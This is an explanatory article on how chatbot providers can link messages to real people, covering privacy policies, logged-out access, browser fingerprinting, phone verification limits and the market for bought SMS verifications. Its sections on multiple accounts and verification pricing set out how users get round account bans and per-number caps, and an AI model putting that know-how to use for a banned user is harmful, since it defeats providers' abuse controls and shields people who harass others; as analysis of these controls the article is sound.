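# Anonymity and traceability of consumer chatbot users

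## What a provider can know about the person typing

Consumer AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that the public uses through a website or phone app. The provider, the company that runs the model and the service, publishes rules on what people may use it for. It enforces those rules mostly by having the model decline requests or by closing the accounts that sent them. Neither measure requires the provider to know who is typing. When someone tells an assistant to do something harmful, can anyone identify them and hold them responsible?

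Anyone who opens the page can give a chatbot orders, so the provider may not know who gave a harmful one. A human employee who receives a harmful order usually gets it from a manager, whose name, contract and position are on record. If the order causes trouble, the firm knows whom to discipline and the police know whom to question.

### Anonymous, pseudonymous, linkable, traceable

Discussions of online identity often confuse four properties. A person is anonymous when an observer cannot tell which member of some group wrote a message. A person is pseudonymous when a lasting label, such as an account, replaces their legal name. Two sessions or accounts are linkable when someone can show that they belong to the same person, whether or not that person's name is known. A message is traceable when someone with enough authority and effort can connect it to a named person.

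Anonymity and traceability can coexist. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, in a post on TeachPrivacy, defines anonymity as speaking without publicly linking one's words to one's real name, and traceability as the ability to trace the words back to the speaker. *Flood Control on the Information Ocean*, by the law professor Michael Froomkin (1996), classifies hidden authorship as anonymous or pseudonymous, and each of those as traceable or untraceable. Its best example of the traceable kind is anon.penet.fi, a Finnish service that forwarded about 8,000 emails a day under numbered aliases. Readers saw only the alias, but the operator, Johan Helsingius, kept an index matching each alias to an email address. In February 1995 the Church of Scientology got the Finnish police to demand one entry, and Helsingius handed it over because he believed they would otherwise seize the whole index.

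A chatbot account has much the same structure, except that the provider both receives the messages and keeps the index. Helsingius was a go-between, and the people who received the messages had no access to his index.

Ruth, a hypothetical user, wants help writing messages that will frighten a former business partner. She starts without an account. The provider receives her prompt, her network address and some details of her browser, but no name, so she is anonymous to the provider. Her visits may still be linkable, because a cookie (a small file the site stores in her browser) can connect today's session to yesterday's. She may also be traceable, because her internet provider can often identify which customer had that address at that time.

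She then opens a free account with an email address and calls herself Frank. The provider can now link everything she types while signed in, across weeks and devices, to one account under that false name. It has learned a good deal about what she does but very little about who she is. When she starts paying, her card links the account to her bank, which checked her identity before issuing the card. Finally, the provider asks for a government document and a live selfie. The provider, or the firm that does the checking for it, then has her legal name and doesn't need to get it from a bank.

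To the former partner, who sees only the messages, Ruth is as anonymous as she was at the start. Anonymity depends on who is looking, so Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, define the anonymity set, the group of possible authors, relative to a particular attacker. They also note that "all correct personal data help to identify", so each true detail Ruth supplies makes her easier to identify. If the cookie from her logged-out sessions is still in the browser when she signs in, the provider could also link those sessions to her account, and a document check in June could then reveal her name as the author of something she typed in March.

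### The chain from message to person

Getting from a harmful message to Ruth means following a series of records, and several different organisations keep them.

| Link | What makes the connection | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Message to session | Time of the request, network address, browser and device details, cookies | Provider |
| Session to account | The sign-in | Provider |
| Account to contact detail | Email address or phone number | Provider |
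| Contact detail to person | Subscriber records, which may be thin or false | Email host or phone company |
| Account to payment | Transaction record | Provider and its payment processor |
| Payment to person | The bank's check on its customer | Bank or card issuer |
| Session to person | Network address matched to a customer at a given time | Internet provider |
| Account to person | Identity document and selfie | Provider or its verification contractor |

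A single complete series of records linking an account to a person is enough to identify the user. A false name on a free account therefore gives very little protection to a user who connects from home, as does a borrowed connection to one who pays with their own card. For an ordinary account, the provider's own records go no further than the contact or payment detail. Another company has to supply the name, generally under legal process (a subpoena, court order or warrant).

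Each outside link depends on someone having kept a record. *From Anonymity to Identification* (Froomkin 2015) gives the example of an internet café. A network address leads to a particular machine in the café, and the trail would end there, except that many countries require cafés to ask for identification and log who used which machine and when. Froomkin calls most people online after the decline of strong anonymity tools "foreseeably traceable", meaning that a government or someone else could predictably find the author without extraordinary effort. By 2015 he thought even experts were losing the ability to avoid being traced this easily. Ruth is foreseeably traceable from her first logged-out prompt if she types it at home on her own connection and takes no precautions.

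Even a complete chain ends at an account holder or subscriber, who may not be the person typing. Several people may share one device, such as a family tablet, although Pfitzmann and Hansen usually assume that exactly one person controls each device to keep their model simple.

Solove thinks something close to this arrangement is right in principle. Under what he calls traceable anonymity, people may speak without giving their names, but a court may unmask them for a compelling reason. He takes seriously the objections that courts may unmask people too readily and that records companies keep to trace wrongdoers may later serve other purposes, including persecution. Both objections apply with some force to chatbots, since a chat log may contain things its author would never have posted in public.

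### What the privacy policies list

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 10 September, gives a reasonable idea of the data available to a provider. The company collects account holders' names, contact information, credentials, dates of birth, payment information and transaction histories. It also collects prompts and any files, images, audio or video submitted with them. From the device it receives the IP address, browser type, operating system, device identifiers, time zone and the time of each request, and it estimates a general location from the IP address. For people on the free and cheapest paid plans, it also records the advertisements they view. Cookies help preserve preferences between sessions for people who are not signed in.

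Someone else's address book could reveal the real name of a user who registered under a pseudonym. A user who connects their phone's address book lets OpenAI upload it and check which contacts also use its services. If Ruth registered as Frank with her real phone number, a friend's address book might give the company the name "Ruth" alongside that number. The policy describes the feature as a way to find contacts and does not list identifying strangers among its purposes.

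Anthropic's policy lists similar data. The wording reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, includes the user's mobile operator or internet provider and "probabilistic identifiers", which generally means statistical guesses that two visits or devices belong to one person. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* announced that from 8 July 2026 the company may also ask consumer users to confirm their age or identity. In the before-and-after text that ConductAtlas published, this "verification data" can include an image of a government document, the number and birth date on it, a photo or video of the user, and a template of the user's facial geometry. Few users will probably be asked, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes checks on a small, flagged subset, with an outside firm, Persona, processing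 the documents.

Attempts to trace a user usually start some time after the message was sent, so how long a provider keeps its records matters as much as what they contain. OpenAI removes deleted conversations and "temporary" chats within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons. It may also keep a banned account's data to protect its services against further abuse. A user who breaks the rules therefore can't count on erasing the evidence by deleting everything.

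OpenAI also promises not to re-identify data after removing identifying details, unless the law requires it. Anthropic seems to keep more freedom to re-identify data. According to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, the company keeps the ability to reconnect flagged content to its source after separating the two, so that it can enforce its terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to share user data without a court order. OpenAI's possible recipients include government authorities and "industry peers", and it can share data if, among other grounds, it determines "in our sole discretion" that its terms have been violated. Anthropic's grounds include a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm.

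A privacy policy lists the data a company may collect, so it is a poor guide to what the company has on a given user. A listed "name", for example, may be whatever the user typed. The Stanford study *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the policies of six American developers and found that the policies often lacked essential information about the companies' practices. All six developers appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some kept chat data indefinitely.

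### When an organisation stands in between

These policies cover consumer accounts. OpenAI's policy excludes content the company processes for business customers, and Anthropic's July changes did not apply to its Team and Enterprise plans or its developer platform. In those cases the provider contracts with an organisation, which has its own relationship with the person typing.

A person using a workplace account is usually easier to identify than a consumer. The employer knows who its staff are, and OpenAI's policy lets the administrators of a business account read what members write. If someone opens a personal account with a work email address, OpenAI may tell the employer about it, or Anthropic may link it to the employer's own account.

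When a company's app sends its users' prompts to a model, the provider sees traffic from one customer, though it may come from thousands of people. To tell them apart, OpenAI asks developers in *Safety checks* to attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for each end user, which the developer makes by hashing an email address or internal user number (scrambling it with a one-way function). When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it can block that code from its models. If a developer's traffic repeatedly reaches high risk levels, OpenAI sends a warning. If such requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model.

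The provider can thus act against a person it cannot name, but it relies on developers to keep blocked users out. OpenAI tells developers to stop these users from opening new accounts, because a new account would ordinarily bring a new code. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to make users register and log in, and notes that requiring a credit card or ID card lowers the risk further. It recommends safety identifiers but does not require them, and for previews that need no login it accepts a code that covers only the session. Another company may also sit between the app and the provider. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that relays such codes from apps to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If an app never asked its users who they were, neither the relay service nor the provider can identify them from the code alone.

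Under EU data protection law, whether a code of this kind counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned comments by former shareholders of a failed Spanish bank, which an EU agency had passed to a consultancy with codes in place of names. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*, the court held that such data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". The test is whether the recipient has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person behind the code. By that reasoning, a safety identifier could be personal data for the developer, who can look up the user, but not for a provider with no way to do so.

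### One person, many accounts

Tracing links an account to a person, but a provider that wants its bans to hold also has to consider how many other accounts that person might have. Computer scientists call one person posing as many a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman said to have many personalities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines the problem in peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers cooperate without anyone in charge. Such networks rely on redundancy for protection. They might store a file on five machines on the theory that five strangers won't all cheat, which fails if one person is operating all five under different names.

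Any rule that counts accounts, such as a daily limit on free messages or a policy of closing an account after repeated violations, depends on each account belonging to a different person. If the provider closes Ruth's account and she registers again with a second email address, her new account starts with no recorded violations.

In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many. Douceur proved that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under assumptions that no real network meets, such as every participant having equal computing resources. A chatbot provider is a central authority of sorts, since it alone issues the accounts. But it normally issues them to anyone who controls an email address or phone number, and one person can control several. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach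 that could eliminate the problem, but it requires someone to ensure that each person gets exactly one identity. Douceur offered no method for that. In practice it takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive for a large service, and the certifier must also discover and revoke lost or stolen identities.

South Korea comes closer than most places to letting a provider tell whether two accounts belong to the same person. The Korean addendum to Anthropic's policy, as ConductAtlas records it, lists "duplication information" among the data the company collects to verify identity and detect fraud. This is a code that Korean identity-checking agencies issue so that a website can tell whether someone has already signed up. Such a code could in principle work without a name attached, because recognising a returning user requires linkability, not traceability. Elsewhere, a provider mostly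 has to rely on making each additional account cost money or take effort, and on looking for signs that two accounts have the same owner.

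## Using a chatbot without an account

ChatGPT required an account until April 2024, when OpenAI opened it to people without one. In its announcement, *Start using ChatGPT instantly* (2024), OpenAI said it aimed to make AI accessible to anyone curious about it. OpenAI has since expanded logged-out access, while two of its largest competitors have withdrawn theirs.

### Which assistants allow it

Logged-out ChatGPT users have had web search since February 2025, as MacRumors' *You Can Now Use ChatGPT Search Without Signing In* (2025) reported. Logged-out access of any kind came later to most of Europe. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page excluded every European country except the UK, but the current one, *The ChatGPT home page*, includes Europe and the UK. Some visitors must still log in before sending a message, depending on their location or network.

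Google's Gemini also works without an account on the web, but with tighter limits. According to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, signed-out visitors are generally restricted to text and cannot choose a model. The Android app always requires an account, as do Gemini's "temporary chats", which do not appear in a user's history.

SpaceXSI, which now runs xAI's chatbot Grok, opens it to logged-out visitors "where available" under its *Terms of Service* (2026). These visitors grant the company full rights to use their data for training where the law permits. xAI (2025) explains in its consumer FAQ that logged-out visitors outside the EU and UK cannot opt out, because the company may keep their content "on an anonymous basis". Perplexity, a search assistant, is free to use without an account, according to Built In's *What Is Perplexity?*. DeleteMe, which sells privacy services, reports that Perplexity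 still collects what logged-out visitors type and trains on it by default.

Microsoft ended logged-out access to Copilot in 2026. In August, a Microsoft manager confirmed to Search Engine Roundtable that all Copilot users would have to log in, although anyone can still read the Copilot answers in Bing's search results (*Microsoft Forcing Copilot Users To Login But Not For Copilot Search Answers*, 2026). One user complained on Microsoft's forum that guest mode had been a convenient way to keep conversations separate (*Copilot on Edge Android InPrivate Now Requires Sign‑In*).

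Tech.co's *How to Use Meta AI on Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram and the Web* found that Meta AI worked without a login in 2024. Meta now requires an account, but a person can create one with just an email address or phone number, and a first and last name are optional. Claude's website also asks visitors to sign in or register, according to *How to Access and Use Anthropic Claude (Sonnet and Opus)*, a guide by the software vendor 99helpers.

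A login requirement like Meta's gives the provider a pseudonymous account, not a name.

### A phone number in place of an account

OpenAI also runs a telephone line, 1-800-ChatGPT, on which people can talk to the model without an account or an internet connection. MacRumors' *You Can Now Call 1-800-ChatGPT Using a Phone Line* (2024) reported that when the line opened in December 2024, anyone with a US number, including a landline, could call for 15 free minutes. Callers in the US and Canada now get 30 minutes a month, according to OpenAI's *1-800-ChatGPT*. OpenAI ended WhatsApp messaging to the number on 15 January 2026 but has since restored it in the European Economic Area.

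Callers are easier to trace than most logged-out visitors to the website. OpenAI links each conversation to the caller's number, counts free minutes against that number and can block it, so the number works much like a pseudonymous account. OpenAI also stores calls and transcripts for a limited period, possibly including a recording of the caller's voice, and may review them for safety. The caller's phone company usually knows who pays for the line.

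### What reaches the provider from a web visitor

If Ruth opens ChatGPT on her laptop at home and types her request without signing in, the provider can receive six kinds of information. They differ in how long they last and how many people have them in common.

| Signal | How long it lasts | Who else may share it | If she clears her cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Hours to months | Her household or office, or many customers of one carrier or VPN | No change |
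| Browser headers | Until the browser or system updates | Everyone with the same setup, often millions | No change |
| Cookie | Until it expires or someone deletes it | Anyone using the same browser profile | Gone |
| Device fingerprint | Often weeks or months, with small changes | From nobody to everyone with an identical device | Little or no change |
| Time of the request | As long as the provider keeps its logs | Anyone active at that moment | No change |
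| Prompt | As long as the provider keeps it | Anyone who might have written it | No change |

The chatbot provider receives the user's IP address with each connection because its server needs somewhere to send the reply. A home router normally presents one public address for every device behind it, so a laptop and a phone in the same home can't be told apart by IP address. The internet provider may change the address when the router restarts, or keep it the same for months.

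Mobile carriers often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address because IPv4, the older version of the internet protocol, has too few addresses for every device to have its own. Under IPv6, the newer version, which has plenty, a device usually changes the last part of its address every day or so, but the first part still points to the household. A VPN relays traffic through its own servers and replaces the user's address with one that many other customers may share.

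Ruth's browser also sends headers, which are lines of text with details such as her browser, operating system and preferred language. The excerpt from xAI's privacy policy that ConductAtlas reproduces lists browser type and version, along with IP address, device type and country. Headers alone rarely single anyone out, because many people have the same combination of browser, operating system and language.

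A cookie is much more precise. The site can store a random number in Ruth's browser on her first visit, and the browser sends it back each time she returns. Chrome deletes cookies after 400 days at most, but a site can renew the cookie at each visit. Closing a private browsing window deletes its cookies. If Ruth clears her cookies, the site will treat her as a new visitor unless it relies on another signal.

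OpenAI lets logged-out visitors opt out of having their chats used for training, but it saves that choice in the browser and advises them to check it again after clearing their browser data. Visitors who clear this data to avoid being recognized may therefore lose the opt-out for their later chats.

When a logged-out visitor creates an account, OpenAI adds their latest conversation to the account's history. If Ruth drafts a threatening message while logged out and then signs up under the name Frank to save it, the draft goes into the history of the Frank account.

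### How distinctive a browser is

A script on a web page can fingerprint a device by reading traits such as its screen size, time zone, installed fonts and the way its graphics hardware draws a test image. Any one trait may be common, but the combination can be rare. Deleting cookies does little to stop fingerprinting, because the script doesn't depend on anything stored in the browser and can read the traits again on the next visit.

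Estimates of how rare these combinations are vary widely. *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010), by Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that 83.6% of about 470,000 fingerprints were unique within the sample. The fingerprints came from visitors to a site for testing one's own browser, who were probably more interested in privacy than most people and may have had more unusual settings. *Hiding in the Crowd* (2018), by Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, found that only 33.6% of about two million fingerprints from a popular French website were unique. Phones were harder to tell apart than computers, with 18.5% unique, presumably because many people own the same model and change little on it.

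*How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Bacis, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) draws on browser data and demographic details from 8,400 people in the United States. Older and lower-income participants were at greater risk of being singled out. The researchers could also, to some extent, infer traits such as age, gender and income from the browser data, so a browser fingerprint may reveal something about a person as well as identify their device.

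These percentages do not apply directly to a chatbot. A fingerprint that is unique among two million may have many duplicates among ChatGPT's users, who numbered more than 100 million a week when OpenAI opened the service to logged-out visitors. Fingerprints also change as browsers update, but Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues, in *FP-STALKER* (2018), linked a browser's changing fingerprints and could follow it for 54 days on average.

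Combining signals reduces the number of possible users much faster. Suppose Ruth uses her phone on a mobile connection, 2,000 customers share her IP address that evening, and one device in 5,000 has the same fingerprint as hers. If the two signals are independent, the expected number of other customers who match both is about 2,000 ÷ 5,000, or 0.4, so she may well be the only match. The true number is probably higher because the signals are not quite independent, since a carrier may have sold the same phone to many of its customers. At home, the fingerprint only has to distinguish her laptop from her family's other devices.

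It is unclear how far providers use fingerprinting to recognise logged-out visitors. OpenAI's privacy policy lists several kinds of data that could be used in a fingerprint, including browser type, device identifiers and time zone, but the company may collect these only for ordinary technical reasons. Providers have a stronger motive to fingerprint visitors when they are looking for banned users who have returned.

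The time of the request reveals little about Ruth by itself, but it is essential for identifying who was using a shared or changing address. An internet provider can't look up who had an address in March without knowing the day and often the second. If thousands of customers share the address, the provider usually also needs the port number, which distinguishes their connections.

Ruth's prompt may identify her more directly than any of the technical data. It might name her former partner, describe the business and explain how they fell out, and perhaps only one person fits that description. Using a private window does not prevent this. The text may also be kept after the session ends. xAI's FAQ states that logged-out users' data will not be retained "for their use" afterwards, which does not rule out the company keeping it for its own use. Such text is "anonymous" in the sense that no account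 is attached to it, but it may include the author's name.

### What visitors give up

A logged-out ChatGPT user can have only one conversation at a time, and starting a new one makes the old one inaccessible. The stronger models may also be unavailable. According to *ChatGPT Without Logging In*, a post on Zenken's company blog, GPT-5.5 Instant and image generation both required a login in mid-2026, though a free account was enough. Google also withholds image generation from signed-out Gemini users, along with file uploads.

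Providers probably limit logged-out use partly to save money. They can cap how many messages each account sends, but a logged-out visitor who clears her cookies may look like a new person with a fresh allowance. Giving logged-out visitors a cheaper model reduces the loss. However, answering a message costs about the same whether or not the sender has a free account, so the limits are probably also meant to encourage registration. Google explains the limits by saying that signing in allows "a more tailored and robust experience", and does not mention abuse.

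When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to logged-out visitors in 2024, it blocked "prompts and generations in a wider range of categories" for them than for account holders, and presented this as a safety measure. A spokesperson said the company had considered how people might misuse such a service, given what GPT-3.5 could do. That assessment concerned an old model without web search. In Kowatek's *ChatGPT no longer requires an account*, a repost of a TechCrunch story, the journalist who had asked for details called the spokesperson's reply "wordy yet largely meaningless". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is now available to everyone without an account* raised the worry that bad actors would no longer have to identify themselves, and reported that OpenAI would monitor logged-out use. OpenAI's current help page mentions no stricter filter, so it is unclear whether one remains.

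Whether the limits reduce harm depends on what the person wants. Ruth needs only a few paragraphs of text, which even a weak model can write if it does not refuse. Losing her chat history might suit her. But someone who wants to make a sexual image of a real person from a photograph can't do it without registering if the service limits uploads and image generation to account holders.

xAI tried a stronger version of this in January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. It restricted image generation to paying subscribers, who have card details on file. Fortune (2026) noted that this cut off the vast majority of users and could in theory make the rest easier to identify, but also that experts, regulators and victims did not consider it a solution. ­Knowing who made an image does not stop that person from making it. A limit that disappears with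 a free registration is weaker still. It mainly stops people who are unwilling to register, and gives the provider a label for the others.

### Bans with no account to close

The Grok terms, which apply to logged-out visitors as well as account holders, prohibit use by "anyone who has been previously removed from the Service". Enforcing that rule against a visitor with no account requires recognising them by some other signal. This is fairly simple on OpenAI's telephone line, because the company can block the caller's number. A caller who thinks the block is a mistake can ask for a review.

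On the web, a provider can refuse a particular message without knowing who sent it. It can also block a browser by its cookie, but that block ends when the cookie expires or is deleted. Blocking an IP address lasts longer but affects more people. On a mobile network, it could shut out thousands of customers because of one person's messages, and once the carrier reassigns the address, the block may affect only people who had nothing to do with those messages.

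Requiring a login is less drastic than blocking a network, since innocent people on that network can still use the chatbot by registering. It also gives the provider an account to close if the abuse happens again. OpenAI does not say whether abuse is one of its reasons for requiring logins on some networks.

A provider could also end logged-out access for everyone, as Microsoft did with Copilot, though Microsoft gave no safety reason. OpenAI could probably do the same without affecting its account holders. Its status page, *Issues accessing ChatGPT for logged-out users* (2026), records a fault on 13 May that OpenAI listed as affecting only logged-out visitors and fixed in under half an hour.

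If OpenAI instead blocked Ruth's home address, her son would lose logged-out access too, while Ruth could still use ChatGPT at work.

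## Email addresses and phone numbers as proof of identity

To open an account, a user usually gives the provider an email address or a phone number. The provider sends a link or a short code there, and the account opens once the user clicks the link or enters the code. Nobody checks the user's name against any record, so a person can register under a false name in a couple of minutes.

### What a link or code proves

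The provider generates a new random value for each link or code, and the value soon expires. If the right value comes back in time, the person signing up could almost certainly read messages sent to that address or number at that moment. The provider doesn't learn the person's name from this. It also can't tell whether they have other addresses and numbers, or other accounts registered with them.

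The phone number on an account may not belong to its user, since a friend can read the code out over the phone. According to Google's *Verify your account*, users whose own number has reached its limit can enter one that belongs to a friend or relative. If Ruth used her sister's number, anyone tracing the Frank account through it would find her sister.

A phone number can also go out of date as proof of identity, because phone companies reassign numbers that customers give up. According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, Claude users can't change the number on an account after verifying it, so an old account may be linked to a number that now belongs to someone else. Investigators would have to ask the phone company who had the number on the day it was verified.

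A reassigned number can also count against its new owner. OpenAI limits how many accounts a number can support, and its *Phone only signups* says that someone may hit the limit because another person had the number before them. The new owner can only contact support or wait for OpenAI to change its system.

### Email addresses and borrowed sign-ins

People can get extra email addresses more easily than extra phone numbers. Free email hosts let people choose their own names, and many also offer aliases, extra addresses that deliver to the same mailbox. Some aliases are visible variations on the main address, so a chatbot provider can recognise them. Others are random strings, and only the company that forwards the mail knows which mailbox they deliver to.

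When someone registers with an app through their Apple account, Apple's Hide My Email can give the app a random relay address and forward the app's messages to the person's real address. A ChatGPT account opened this way may contain only the relay address, as OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* mentions in its advice to people who cannot find their subscription.

If Ruth opens the Frank account like this, OpenAI can email her without knowing her everyday address. Apple knows that address, and probably also her phone number, her devices and the card she uses to buy apps. She has more privacy from OpenAI than if she had given it her everyday address. But a court that can demand records from both companies might find her more easily than if she had opened a throwaway mailbox, because Apple knows far more about her than a free email host would.

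Signing in through Google, Apple or Microsoft replaces the emailed link. That company confirms to the chatbot provider that this is the same account as before. Google also passes on the name on the account, but users choose that name themselves. A stable code for the Google or Apple account is more useful, because it lets the provider recognise the account even if the email address changes. The provider also benefits from any checks Google or Apple ran when the user created the account.

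Some providers also ask for a phone number because most people have only one or two, while a second Google account is about as easy to open as a second email account.

### Which assistants ask for a phone number

OpenAI used to require a phone check at signup. A check is now "not generally required" to create an account or use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* OpenAI may ask for one when someone opens Codex, its coding agent, in the ChatGPT desktop app. It always requires one before issuing a developer's first API key, which lets a program send requests to its models, but not for later keys. Ruth only wants a few threatening paragraphs, so she may never have to give OpenAI a phone number.

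Anthropic is stricter and requires every new Claude user to enter a phone number from a place where it offers the service and type in a six-digit code. Anthropic says it uses the number only to verify accounts, but a court could still order the company to disclose it.

Gemini uses ordinary Google Accounts, and Google asks for a phone check only in some cases.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini (Google Account) |
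|---|---|---|---|
| When the provider asks for a number | Not generally; sometimes for Codex; always for a first API key | Always, for a new account | Sometimes, when a person creates an account or signs in |
| Limit per number | Three verifications | Three accounts | Google does not publish its limit |
| Landlines | Refused | Refused | Accepted if the user chooses a voice call |
| Internet-based numbers | Refused | Refused | No general rule published; Google limits some carriers |

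OpenAI refuses internet-based phone numbers because it associates them with more fraud and abuse. These numbers work through software instead of a SIM card, so a single customer can rent thousands of them.

OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* gives the cap of three. OpenAI also lets new users in 13 countries open a ChatGPT account with only a phone number, though they must add an email address before they can subscribe. It is hard to predict from the examples on its help page whether a particular number will still work for sign-up. In one example, a person with three accounts, only one of which has had a phone check, cannot use the number to open a fourth. In another, a person who has used the number for two checks can delete one account and open a new one after 30 days.

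After a user deletes an account, OpenAI normally removes the phone number from its system within about a month. It doesn't promise this if it disabled the account for breaking its rules, so if OpenAI bans the Frank account, Ruth can't count on deleting the account to free her phone number.

Google asks for further verification before it unlocks certain features that people are likely to abuse. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* lists options including a texted code, a check of the user's device, a selfie video and a government document. A user may also ask another account holder to vouch for them. Unlike a phone check, this gives the person vouching a reason to be careful, because Google may restrict that person's account too if the user later breaks its rules. Google does not say whether any Gemini features require this verification.

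Google is also moving away from texted codes. Android Authority's *Google shares details on its plan to ditch SMS codes* (2025) describes a plan in which the user scans a QR code with a phone, which then tries to confirm its number directly with the carrier. In some cases the phone sends a text to Google instead of receiving one. CyberScoop, a security news site, quoted Google as saying it was replacing texted codes "in certain situations" when people create accounts. Because a six-digit code is easy to pass on, the new method may make it harder to borrow or rent someone else's number, but it still confirms only that the person has access to a phone.

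### What a texted code costs

Someone can open many accounts without having many phones, because companies sell phone verifications one at a time. The vendor supplies a number, receives the code and passes it to the buyer. The chatbot provider then holds a working number that can be traced to the vendor, whose records may or may not help trace the buyer.

Free websites and apps offered something similar years ago by publishing every text sent to their numbers. For *Your Code is 0000*, Moreno, Matic and colleagues (2023) collected almost 71 million messages sent to 17,141 numbers on 29 of these services over about a year from April 2021. Nearly 80% of the messages contained a one-time code, a single-use link or both, up from 67.6% in a 2018 study. Some users presumably just wanted to keep their own number private. A code sent to such a number doesn't even prove that the person signing up controls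 it, since anyone using the service can read the message.

Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues examined the paid market in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks vendors' prices and stock for more than 500 online platforms. The average prices in the table below cover July 2024 to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

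| Country of the number | Average price of one verification | Cost per account if 90% of attempts succeed | Cost per account if 21% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $5.48 | $23.48 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3.60 | $15.43 |
| United States | $0.26 | $0.29 | $1.24 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.48 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.09 | $0.38 |

The last two columns allow for failed attempts. If each attempt costs *p* and succeeds with probability *s*, a buyer needs 1/*s* attempts on average, so an account costs *p*/*s*. The researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts themselves and succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. Applying those rates to other countries and platforms is only illustrative. The formula applies only if the vendor charges for failed attempts, and it leaves out other losses, such as when a platform bans an IP address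 after a failed registration.

Dek attributes much of the difference between the two vendors to the kind of number they supplied. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data showing that they come from a business service, and many platforms block them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier is much harder to tell from a normal customer's. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse internet-based numbers, so vendors have to buy SIM cards and the equipment to run them. This probably makes extra accounts more expensive, but it doesn't close the market.

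COTSI's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms for which vendors sell verifications. The national average prices combine hundreds of platforms that differ widely, so they don't show what an OpenAI verification costs. Worldwide, a verification averaged $0.10 for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The gap was larger for a US number, at $0.08 for X and about $3 for WhatsApp, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Roozenbeek thought that stricter vetting might explain the higher prices for messaging apps. If so, a chatbot provider has some influence over the price of verifications for its own service.

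COTSI weights its averages by the number of verifications on offer, so they reflect vendors' asking prices more than what customers paid. Samuel Woolley of the University of Pittsburgh, who reviewed the paper for *Science*, told Reuters that the method of measuring costs was sound.

A verified account may not last long. WhatsApp said that it also screens users by "technical and behavioral signals", and Roozenbeek accepts that a platform may still block an account after the code has worked. The prices measure only the cost of opening a verified account, but that may be the only cost that matters to someone like Ruth, who needs one extra account for one evening.

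### Several accounts on one number

Dividing price by success rate assumes that every account needs its own verification from a vendor, but a person who buys a SIM card can use it to verify several accounts, up to the provider's cap. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this saves. The paper uses "identity amortization" for cases where a set of accounts costs strictly less to create when the accounts can share a resource, such as a phone number, than when each has its own.

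If a SIM card costs *K* and supports up to *m* accounts, and each account has other costs *c*, then an account costs *K*/*m* + *c* when the card is fully used. One research example uses figures for Google accounts. SIM cards cost $0.14 to $0.42 each in bulk, so at an assumed five accounts per card, the SIM adds 2.8 to 8.4 cents per account. An email address and a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) add about 0.6 cents, for a total of 3.4 to 9.0 cents. Buying a separate verification code for each account would bring the total to 14.6 cents, so a company that assumed one code per account would overestimate the cost of creating accounts by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

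The prices date from 2013 and 2014, and Maleki and colleagues use the example to test their method, not to estimate what accounts cost now. They chose five accounts per card because an earlier study had found that 58% of abusive accounts were in groups of five or more that shared a phone number. The actual number per card may have been higher.

These old data also suggest that sellers cut costs in this way. The cheapest phone-verified Google accounts sold for 8.5 cents, while an account with its own code would have cost 14.6 cents, so the sellers must have shared numbers or found a cheaper source. Prices also fell by 30 to 40% while sellers relied heavily on free internet-based numbers, then recovered after Google penalised registrations from the services that sellers abused most. The timing doesn't prove that Google's action caused the recovery, but it fits the reason OpenAI gives for refusing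 such numbers.

A cap on accounts per number reduces the saving from sharing a SIM card, and a low enough cap removes it. In the example, a code costs $0.14 and a SIM card costs $0.42, so sharing a card among three accounts costs the same as buying three codes. A limit of three accounts per number therefore removes the saving. If the card costs only $0.14, sharing it between two accounts halves the cost, so only a limit of one would remove the saving.

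OpenAI and Anthropic both allow three accounts per phone number. Whether that limit is low enough depends on current prices, and nobody has collected a complete set. Maleki and colleagues reran the example with the Cambridge code prices and the old SIM prices. They found that to remove the saving from sharing a SIM card, the limit would have to be one account per number in the United States and between one and four in the United Kingdom. On those figures, a limit of three is probably too high for American numbers, because a $0.42 card shared by three accounts would cost 14 cents per account, compared with 26 cents for a separate code.

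A lower limit on accounts per phone number wouldn't affect a person who wants one account and has their own phone, but it would inconvenience families that share a number and people who keep work and private accounts apart. Raising the cost of every account would affect everyone. In the example, raising it enough to reduce the overestimate to a factor of 1.2 would make an honest person's single account 2.3 times as expensive.

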